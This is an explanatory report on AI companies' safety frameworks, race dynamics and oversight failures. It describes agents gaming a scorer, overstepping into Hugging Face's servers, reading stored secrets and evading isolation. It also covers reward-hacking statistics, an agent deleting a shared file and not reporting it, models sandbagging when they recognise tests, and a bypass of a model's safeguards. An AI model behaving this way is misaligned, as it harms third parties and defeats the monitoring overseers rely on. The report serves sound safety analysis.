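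Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, describes how staff set capability thresholds. They identify the main foreseeable routes to severe harm, then the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to follow one of them.

OpenAI then tests its models, first with quick automated tests, and can add expert testers or slower outside evaluations. Google also sets "alert thresholds" to warn its staff that a model may cross the real threshold before the next full assessment.

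If a model is over or close to the threshold, the company adds safeguards. Anthropic's include classifiers (separate programs that detect and block dangerous exchanges), rewards for people who find ways around them, and protection against theft of the model's weights. Trusted users can get exemptions from the classifiers.

Finally, the company decides whether to release the model. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. For its higher thresholds, Google requires a *safety case*, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a company that finds a risk unacceptable must add safeguards and then assess the model again from the beginning, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the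 *Safety & Security Chapter*.

### Which threats are on the lists?

| Threat | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google (April 2026) | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Two thresholds | Two thresholds | Threshold | Must assess |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No threshold | Research only | Threshold | Must assess |
| Cyberattacks | No separate threshold | Two thresholds | Threshold | Must assess |
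| Harmful manipulation | No threshold | Dropped in 2025 | Exploratory threshold | Must assess |
| Misalignment or loss of control | Threshold | Research only | Threshold | Must assess |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Threshold | Two thresholds | Two thresholds | Not one of the four named risks |

Biological and chemical weapons are the only threat that all four documents treat as a full priority. But the Code also expects the companies that sign it to look for other large-scale risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

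In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. It covers the Code's four risks, so it adds manipulation and loss of control to the company's list. It also sets a much lower threshold for severe harm, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The Preparedness Framework counts only harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI (2026) still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

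AI that speeds up AI research is an odd item on a list of threats, because faster research isn't itself a catastrophe. Anthropic included it because it could make the other threats develop very quickly. Google calls it a "cross-cutting risk factor", and it fits the definition of a shared risk factor used here. So the three companies already do some broad work under the heading of named threats. They can do this because their staff can try to measure this factor, unlike racing, from the company's own records.

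### What the thresholds have changed so far

The clearest results are in biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review guided by more than 100 experts, says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. By that standard, an inconclusive result is a reason for caution. The Active Site trial was too small to have justified removing the safeguards.

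In August 2026, after testing its unreleased model Astra, OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. A model at that level could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Because of this finding, OpenAI announced the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls.

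Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave more detail. For two weeks, the company had stopped one kind of training on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. It had also expanded its monitoring, which it estimated would use about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

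Those are expensive steps for a company to take because of a test result, but the test was only one reason. OpenAI's agents had also broken into another company's systems in July. By 17 November, a version of Astra had been released and the firm Artificial Analysis was ranking it. The safeguards may have delayed that release, but OpenAI's two posts give no earlier date to compare it with.

OpenAI also had to improvise part of its response. Its framework called for halting development of a Critical model until the company had specified good enough safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, had already pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified them. In August the company chose the new controls itself and continued the work that met them. It acknowledged that it needed an approach beyond the existing framework.

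### Anthropic crosses its own line

Anthropic would reach its threshold for AI-accelerated research if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It would also reach the threshold if it were to "observe or expect" a doubling of its normal rate of AI progress, provided that automation was plausibly responsible for much of the increase and the trend seemed likely to speed up further.

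Doubling the rate of progress is a more demanding test than it sounds, because progress compounds. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of training methods each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that rate means making two such years of progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

In November 2026, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* on an outside check by METR, which had spent about 11 weeks analysing Anthropic's internal data and had interviewed its staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that much of the speedup came from AI itself.

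Five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared successive versions of the filing. The final version based the decision on Anthropic's overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on its observations of current ones. The day before, the company had published its assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it did not consider to have met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the assessment is about a single model, while the filing is about the direction of the company's research.

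It makes sense for expectations to count, because by the time a model's test scores show that research has sped up, the research behind those scores is finished. Anthropic admits in its filing that in the past it noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened.

However, outsiders can't easily check an expectation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid speeding up other developers. Zinner adds that the missing material includes forecasts for future models. The public therefore knows that Anthropic thinks it has crossed the threshold, but not how much acceleration it expects or when.

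Crossing the line does not oblige Anthropic to stop. The company plans to log all its critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic checks of its models' alignment. These steps are useful but much weaker than the promise in the first version of the policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, that version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

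These episodes show that thresholds can change what companies do, but not that a threshold has prevented an attack. In the Inter99 screening trial, better habits did not lead to less heart disease, and nobody can run a similar trial of safety frameworks.

### Why it helps to name the threat

Even so, when a company names a threat, other people can point out what it gets wrong about that threat. In its August risk report, Anthropic put its acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR saw the unredacted version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. It thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't. More data could settle this narrow disagreement about a number, but it couldn't settle an argument about racing in the same way, because racing has no agreed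 unit.

Naming threats also makes it easier to hold people responsible. If a model turned out to help novices make a pathogen, investigators could ask who ran the biology tests, what the results were and who approved the release. The EU Code requires a company to send the authorities a report on its risk analysis and safeguards before it puts a model on the market, according to the law firm BCLP. A regulator can then compare what the company predicted with what happened.

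The remedy can be narrow too. A classifier can block questions about making pathogens more dangerous and still let a doctor ask about antibiotics. The EU Code's drafters wanted developers to invent more methods that reduce biological risk without unduly limiting useful medical work, even though such precision takes more effort. Slowing all AI development would reduce many risks at once, but it would also delay whatever good the models might do, which is the kind of side effect Rose warned about.

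These advantages depend on choosing the right threats and being able to test for them. Critics doubt both.

### What the lists leave out

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025), Coggins, Saeri and colleagues compared the framework with the 24 risk areas also used in the Delphi survey of experts. They found that it prioritised three areas for evaluation, and they counted the other 21 as lower priorities. The framework calls for some research on three of those 21, but for neither evaluation nor research on the remaining 18, which include disinformation, concentration of power and the risks of many AI systems interacting.

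Racing is one of the three areas marked for research. Governance failure is among those marked for evaluation, probably because OpenAI worries that self-improving AI would outpace its current oversight. That problem is much narrower than weak government, so "three out of 24" may overstate the coverage.

In another way, the count makes the framework look worse than it is, because it gives toxic content the same weight as weapons, and few people expect toxic content to kill millions. Two of the three areas that OpenAI evaluates (dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks) had the highest chances of catastrophe in the Delphi survey. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the worst risks would get enough attention, and that it deals with lesser harms elsewhere.

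That defence works for toxic content but not for concentration of power, to which the same experts gave almost as high a chance of catastrophe. The reason for the gap is probably the way OpenAI chooses its threats. To get full tracking, a threat must meet five criteria:

- there is a plausible route from the model to severe harm
- someone can measure the relevant capability
- the harm would be severe
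- it would not have been possible with the tools of 2021
- it would happen at once, or nobody could reverse it.

A slow shift of power towards a few companies could meet the first and third criteria and fail the second. No test of a single model would detect it. The criteria are sensible for deciding what to test, but dangers that are hard to measure can be just as serious.

Which threats a company tracks depends heavily on its criteria. OpenAI tracked persuasion until April 2025, then dropped it because it did not fit the company's criteria. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was not convinced by the company's reasoning. He asked o3, one of OpenAI's own models, to assess it. The response described the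 reasoning as "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research subject.

Thirteen months later, OpenAI listed manipulation again in the document it wrote to satisfy the new laws. The company still argues that watching for influence campaigns after release catches them better than testing models beforehand. That argument is reasonable, because a campaign consists of thousands of messages that may each look harmless. But the episode suggests that outside pressure can correct a company's list when its own criteria don't.

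Defenders can also say that a short list is easy to extend. Google has added lower "tracked" levels to catch significant risks before they become severe. One of these levels covers models that might be able to evade basic oversight. OpenAI keeps a research list for threats it can't yet measure. Both are improvements, but neither helps with a danger that doesn't come from any one model's capabilities.

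### When models recognise a test

Bengio and colleagues report that models have become harder to test reliably before release. Models can more often tell a test from real use, and they exploit loopholes in the tests. A dangerous capability could therefore go unnoticed until people are using the model.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose there is a one in five chance that a new model has crossed a threshold, and a test catches nine in ten models that have crossed it and never gives a false alarm. If the model passes, the chance that it has crossed the threshold falls to about 2.4%. Now suppose that models sometimes recognise the test and hold back, so that it catches only half of those that have crossed. The chance after a pass is then about 11%, but the company would see the same result in both cases.

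The companies have several safeguards in case tests understate what a model can do. OpenAI treats a test score as the minimum a model can do, and has sometimes assumed that a model was over a threshold because it couldn't rule that out. If a model seems to be underperforming on purpose, OpenAI's framework recommends either finding a way to make it show its full ability or using a cautious upper estimate. Google can judge whether AI is speeding up its research partly by how fast that research progresses, which would be harder for a model to fake than a test score. OpenAI now also monitors its most capable models while they work, and expects staff to pause any activity that raises a serious alarm they can't clear within 30 minutes.

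If nobody can rule out anything, assuming the worst means that every new model counts as over the threshold, and a company can no longer use the threshold to decide which models need the most care. The company also still has to find a way to check that its safeguards work.

This problem is more serious for loss of control than for biological misuse. In biological misuse the attacker is a person, so a company can hire people to try to get past its classifiers, and they will do their best whether or not the model knows it is being tested. In loss of control the model itself may be the adversary, and a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would pass the tests meant to show that it is safe. Anthropic says in its policy that it can't guarantee meeting its standard for this threat, partly because the technology may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. The case for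 targeted work is therefore considerably stronger for biological misuse than for loss of control.

### When only one company keeps the rule

A threshold protects the public only if the company acts on it. Coggins and colleagues found that OpenAI's framework "requests" safety measures but never "demands" them, meaning that nobody has to comply. The chief executive can reject the safety group's recommendations or decide without it. The framework also gives him more freedom to release a dangerous model if other developers have already released a similar one.

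Google's framework similarly lets Google consider rivals' public models when it decides whether to release its own. If a rival's model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, a new model adds little risk. This is reasonable for a single decision, but if every company reasons this way, the one with the weakest safeguards sets the standard for all of them.

The companies largely agree that some safety measures depend on the whole industry adopting them. Google says that some of its own measures would otherwise do society little good. Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures alone. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

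Critics may see this argument as an excuse, and it is convenient for a company that wants to keep building, but it could be true. Either way, it means that the success of targeted work depends on a shared risk factor.

The best reply is that voluntary frameworks were always meant to lead to further steps. GovAI points out that laws in California and New York and the EU's AI Act built on them. Legislators could require companies to assess biological risk because companies had already shown that it was possible.

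### A flaw in the mathematics

Even a well-enforced list can miss a threat. On 5 December 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* reported that each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government first and have not said which algorithms are affected. They say there is no immediate threat to the public.

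OpenAI's thresholds for cyberattacks describe a model that finds flaws in software or breaks into defended systems. A weakness in an algorithm's mathematics is a different kind of problem, because everyone who relies on the algorithm has to replace it, whereas a software company can fix a bug in its own program. An attack that used the weakness would still count as a cyberattack, so the lists partly covered the threat, but no threshold described it.

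Fortunately, replacements already existed. Cryptographers had been preparing for years for quantum computers, which could in theory break much of today's encryption, and the US government had adopted "post-quantum" standards designed to withstand them. According to the joint statement, the newly discovered weaknesses do not affect those standards. Work against one named threat had produced a defence against another, because both threatened the same older algorithms.

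Defenders of targeted work can fairly claim these standards as a success. They count as targeted work by the test used here, because they would have kept nearly all their value if quantum computers had been the only danger. Someone who had asked in 2020 for money to prepare for "unknown threats to encryption" might have had trouble saying what to build. Because the threat was specific, the cryptographers knew what their designs had to withstand and could try to break each other's.

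That was partly luck, though. Five days earlier, Anthropic had published a new attack, discovered by one of its models, on certain problems in lattice mathematics, which also underlies the main post-quantum standards. A panel of cryptographers concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break the standards, but the panel expects it to improve. If AI had found a serious flaw in the new algorithms instead of the old ones, the years of preparation for quantum computers would have moved people towards the weaker system. A broader precaution would be to design software so that its owners can quickly replace any algorithm that fails.

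The new standards also protect only the systems that use them. Anthropic and OpenAI had not finished switching to them when they made their announcement, and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

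## How do racing and weak oversight raise AI risk?

Precautions slow a developer down and cost money, and a rival who skips them may get ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this problem, in which teams that all want to avoid a disaster still take a large risk of one.

### A race between two teams

The teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's safety level affects the outcome. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

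A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is the team's *enmity* towards the others. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that don't know how capable either of them is. They choose the same safety level, so each has an even chance of winning. Now suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. A win is worth *s* to it and a loss is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*, so it gains *ε* × *se*/*μ*. But half the time it would have won anyway, and its AI is now more likely to fail, which costs it *ε*/2. Both teams keep cutting until the gain only just matches the cost:

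*se*/*μ* = 1/2, so *s* = *μ*/(2*e*)

(If this is more than 1, both teams take every precaution.) With *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50%, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25. If both chose total safety, each team's expected payoff would be 0.5, but either team could then raise its own by lowering its safety level.

The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when *μ* = 1:

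| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams lowers the risk, because a team that can accept losing has less reason to take risks to win. Adding teams raises the risk in every column of the table, because a team with a one-in-five chance of winning has less to lose by making its own AI dangerous than a team with better odds.

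Information about capabilities can raise the risk of disaster, because a team that knows it is weak takes extra risks to make up for it. When every team's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but its lead limits how careful it can be. Its safety level is its lead divided by *e*. With capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 and full enmity (*e* = 1), the winner's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If the weaker team's capability were 0.75 instead, the chance would be 95%.

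The risk also depends on *μ*, which measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. Doubling *μ* to 2 lowers the three figures in the top row to 0%, 33% and 42%. When skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can make the race safer, because a weak, reckless team is then unlikely to win.

### How later models change the picture

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that Armstrong and colleagues assume a disaster would hurt every firm equally. *To regulate or not* (2019) drops that assumption. It models a race over many rounds in which careless developers move faster but risk losing everything they have gained, while the others are unharmed. This reasonably describes a company ruined by its own faulty product, but Armstrong and colleagues' model is closer to a catastrophe that harms everyone.

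Fear of a catastrophe may do little to slow the race when everyone would share the harm. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the usual advice to investors, to wait when a mistake would be costly and irreversible, fails here because the shared catastrophe cancels out of each competitor's calculation. Suppose a developer believes there is a 20% chance of disaster whoever goes first. Waiting would leave that risk unchanged and let a rival win the prize. If the developer thought waiting would cut the risk to 10%, the danger would be a reason to wait.

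In other models, the danger can deter racing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. If the risk is low, they can race forever, but a high risk rules racing out. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. If these models are right, convincing evidence of danger could itself slow a race.

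Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to hold back. This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that ignorance is safest, because the teams in their model each choose a safety level without any agreement between them. Firms that are trying to hold back together need to know that neither is secretly rushing ahead. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can get in the way of building trust.

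*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* reports that, in a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. This matches the older model's result on the number of competitors.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support for the idea that racing makes AI development less safe. But an idealised race leaves out the lawsuits, regulators and customers that can punish a real company for being careless.

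### Do developers really cut corners?

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race between countries would take time and money away from safety research, make it harder for rivals to cooperate on that research, and encourage secrecy. Grey and Segerie expect something similar among companies, writing that when one developer announces a breakthrough, others often cut short their planned safety evaluations to release something of their own.

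Direct evidence of this is thin. In 2025, the technology news site The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4. A shorter review isn't necessarily worse, since a company can automate some tests. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reports that several prominent safety researchers resigned from leading AI companies in 2024, complaining that commercial deadlines were taking priority over safety. They knew their employers well, but they may have been more critical than colleagues who stayed.

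The companies' published policies are better evidence, because they state openly what a rival's behaviour could change. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises to do four things first:

- confirm that the risks have really changed
- announce the adjustment publicly
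- judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

Fortune reported that the clause drew criticism. Its conditions are sensible, though OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them. The clause resembles the process Armstrong and colleagues had in mind, in which teams repeatedly lower their safety a little in response to one another.

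Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards weren't ready. According to the Indian news site Firstpost, the company said the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The news site Semafor quotes an executive who saw no sense in making commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The current version of the policy, from July 2026, keeps some commitments that apply only when Anthropic can be confident that the other relevant developers are taking the same precautions. Anthropic changed the policy in response to the prospect of a race, though it acknowledges that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses and careless ones overtake it, has not yet arisen.

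Yet nine months later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 30 November 2026). OpenAI had also paused some training in August. These decisions count against the idea that competition always stops companies from slowing down, but they don't show that it has no effect. A pause in general release may lose a company customers without slowing its research much.

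In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that the probability of an AI disaster depends on what developers and governments do, rather than being fixed. For example, he says it depends on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold back a model when something looks wrong. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI staff saw that something was wrong and let the work continue.

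### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing how well they could attack software. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI had given them fewer safeguards than its public models have because it wanted to find out what they could do.

The main accounts are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR found that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to send each other more than 70,000 messages and files. Many of the agents were stuck on tasks that were unintentionally impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the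 board were among those 198.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. But they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found the answers. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Since the program made no such check, the attack did not improve their scores. Some agents declined to take part, and a few tried to stop others.

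*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

OpenAI had several chances to stop them:

| Date | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
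|---|---|---|
| Late May | Used an earlier message board and reached the internet | One team noticed, but the leaders of the July response didn't know about the board |
| 27 June | Used the board to move through the network | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue |
| 4–8 July | Overloaded a shared internal service until it failed | Security staff rebuilt the service, which erased the board, and testing resumed |
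| 8–13 July | Built a new board and attacked Hugging Face | No program was monitoring the agents' reasoning |
| 19–20 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led staff to begin stopping the tests and to connect the activity to Hugging Face |

Isolation failed because the agents shared an internal service that was connected to the internet. The repair in early July removed the board but did not change the models' behaviour. OpenAI later found that agents in one training run had increasingly probed systems they weren't supposed to touch, and that the training had rewarded some of this probing.

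The lack of monitoring is harder to excuse. OpenAI already had programs that read a model's written reasoning and flag suspicious plans. It used them on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. The company estimates that the monitors it was using by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though the July versions might have done worse. OpenAI also found that the controls on its public product could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack computer infrastructure during the same test. A company may have good reason to remove such controls to see everything a model can do, but it can still monitor the test.

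The test behind the incident was targeted work, meant to measure one dangerous skill, and poor oversight let it cause real harm. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first treated the break-in mainly as a security problem, then concluded that misaligned models had driven it. A list of named threats could therefore class the incident as a cyberattack or as a step towards loss of control, but the missing monitors were a risk factor in either case.

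Outside checks were also weak. The model most responsible was for internal use only, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that European rules may not cover it. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, writes in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards from the investigation.

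METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It found the company forthcoming and reported no important redactions beyond those it marked. It also admitted that it depends on good relations with AI companies. METR worried about discouraging them from inviting investigators again, and this affected some of its drafting decisions, although it stands by its conclusions. An inspector with a legal right to the records would have less reason to worry about staying on good terms with the companies.

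It is much less clear whether racing played a part. OpenAI blames its training, gaps in its safeguards and a slow response to warnings, not pressure from competitors. That doesn't rule out racing, because a company has little reason to volunteer that it was in a hurry. Sabin reports that in the weeks after the break-in, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during testing. Similar trouble at three companies suggests a shared cause, but that could just as easily be the way they all train their models as the race between them.

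### Why some models cheat far more than others

The agents' behaviour was an extreme case of *reward hacking*, getting a good score by cheating instead of doing the task. In December 2026, the security firm Gray Swan published a comparison of how often 20 models do this. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent in the test that was supposed to free up storage space. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

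Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table also includes figures from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results.

| Developer | Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
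| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small gaps in this table may mean little. Each scenario can change a model's average by at most 4 percentage points, so a single scenario could account for the gap between Astra and the two Claude models. The gap between Google's best and worst models must involve at least 14 scenarios.

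Rose's distinction between causes of cases and causes of incidence applies to cheating by AI agents. An impossible task may explain why an agent cheats on one run and not another, and it seems to explain the cheating in the Hugging Face incident. But Gray Swan gives every model the same scenarios, so some difference between the models must explain why one cheats nearly 80 times as often as another.

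Racing is unlikely to explain the differences between the rates in the table, because all these developers are racing. It might still be raising every rate, but researchers would need to compare rushed models with unrushed ones to find out.

Company culture alone can't explain the spread in cheating rates. The seven models that cheat least all come from OpenAI and Anthropic, but Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, which is most of the range across all models. Release date can't explain the spread either, because Gray Swan's reports on Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen are dated six days apart, and one model cheats more than twice as often as the other.

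How developers train each model is a likelier explanation. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured cheating separately in July. According to 茄子 (2026), in the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告*, AISI thought cheating depended largely on training methods, including alignment training, and not just on a model's capability. Two Anthropic models cheated in 7.8% and 9.1% of AISI's test runs, and three OpenAI models cheated in 11.4% to 14.1%. Gray Swan's tests ranked the two companies in the opposite order. The tests and models were different, but the reversal is another sign that a low rate isn't a fixed trait of a company.

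The break-in may even have led to OpenAI's improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% of AISI's runs, while its successor, GPT-6.2 Sol, cheated in 1.1% of Gray Swan's. After July, OpenAI expanded its training to reward models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but the two rates come from different tests, so comparing them can't measure the training's effect.

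Training a model not to cheat may help with more than loss of control, the threat under which Gray Swan lists reward hacking. AISI warned that cheating can make tests of a model's abilities less reliable, and companies depend on such tests for every threat on their lists.

### Are these factors too vague to measure?

A sceptic can object that "racing" and "weak oversight" each cover many different things. There is no direct measure of a company's enmity, and *μ* is no easier to measure. Experts who rated "competitive dynamics" in the Delphi survey could each have had a different kind of race in mind. Without a way to tell whether a factor has risen or fallen, a funder can't know whether its grants are working.

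The best reply is to measure the parts. Investigators could establish whether monitors were running on OpenAI's tests, how long an alert went unanswered and who had the authority to stop a run. AISI could count cheating because it defined the term narrowly, as going outside the task's scope or breaking an explicit rule. It used another model to search the records, and because that model can miss cases, it treats the counts as minimums. Epidemiologists also get by with crude measures. Marmot's study of civil servants used job level, which stands in for many aspects of a person's life.

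This works better for oversight than for racing. Someone could record how many weeks each developer tests a model before release, but a drop might be due to competition, better automation or a less dangerous model. Companies may also improve whatever the public measures and neglect the rest. The objection is therefore a good reason to break "weak oversight" into specific failures, but it is a more serious problem for anyone who claims to know how much of the danger comes from racing.

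### Does racing pay for safety?

Anthropic argues that if a responsible developer stopped while others went ahead, it would lose its ability to do safety research. This argument has some merit. Researchers need advanced models to study how such models go wrong, and monitoring thousands of agents takes a lot of computing power, which a company has to pay for. A safety team without advanced models or enough computing power would have struggled to investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

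But joining a race can also make it more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with full enmity and every team's capability public, two teams with capabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 face a 60% chance of disaster. If a third team with a capability of 0.8 joins and wins, its lead is only 0.1, and the chance rises to 90%. The new team would need a capability above 1.1 to make the race safer. The model gives every team the same values, so it can't represent a company that stays careful on principle, and Anthropic's case depends on being such a company. But it does show that a new team can win and still make disaster more likely if its lead is small.

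The money also has to be spent where the danger is. OpenAI had paid for monitors that it estimated could have warned it in time, but it had not turned them on for these tests.

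## Can racing and weak oversight be reduced?

Nobody outside OpenAI could check whether its monitors were running during the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. In 2026 governments and companies tried to close gaps like this one with many promises and a few binding rules. Only some of these visibly changed what developers did.

### Testing before release

Developers can't gain an advantage by skipping a test if it is compulsory, but no federal law in the United States requires one. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a voluntary version. It told security agencies to develop a classified measure of how good AI models are at cyberattacks. Developers of the most skilled models could then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the models with other trusted partners. The order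 expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

Ten days later, the government used compulsion anyway. This timeline draws on Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and on the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from a left-leaning think tank:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners |
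| 12 June | The government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both from everyone |
| 26 June | The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. At its request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group |
| 1 July | Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide |
| 8 July | Axios reported that the government had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch |
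| Early August | The government reportedly finished its testing framework but did not publish it |

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it find software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic replied that every model it tried could write the same code, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, the withdrawal can't have kept that ability from attackers.

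It did change Anthropic's behaviour, though. The company trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but the filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. The company also promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to help with the testing, and computing power.

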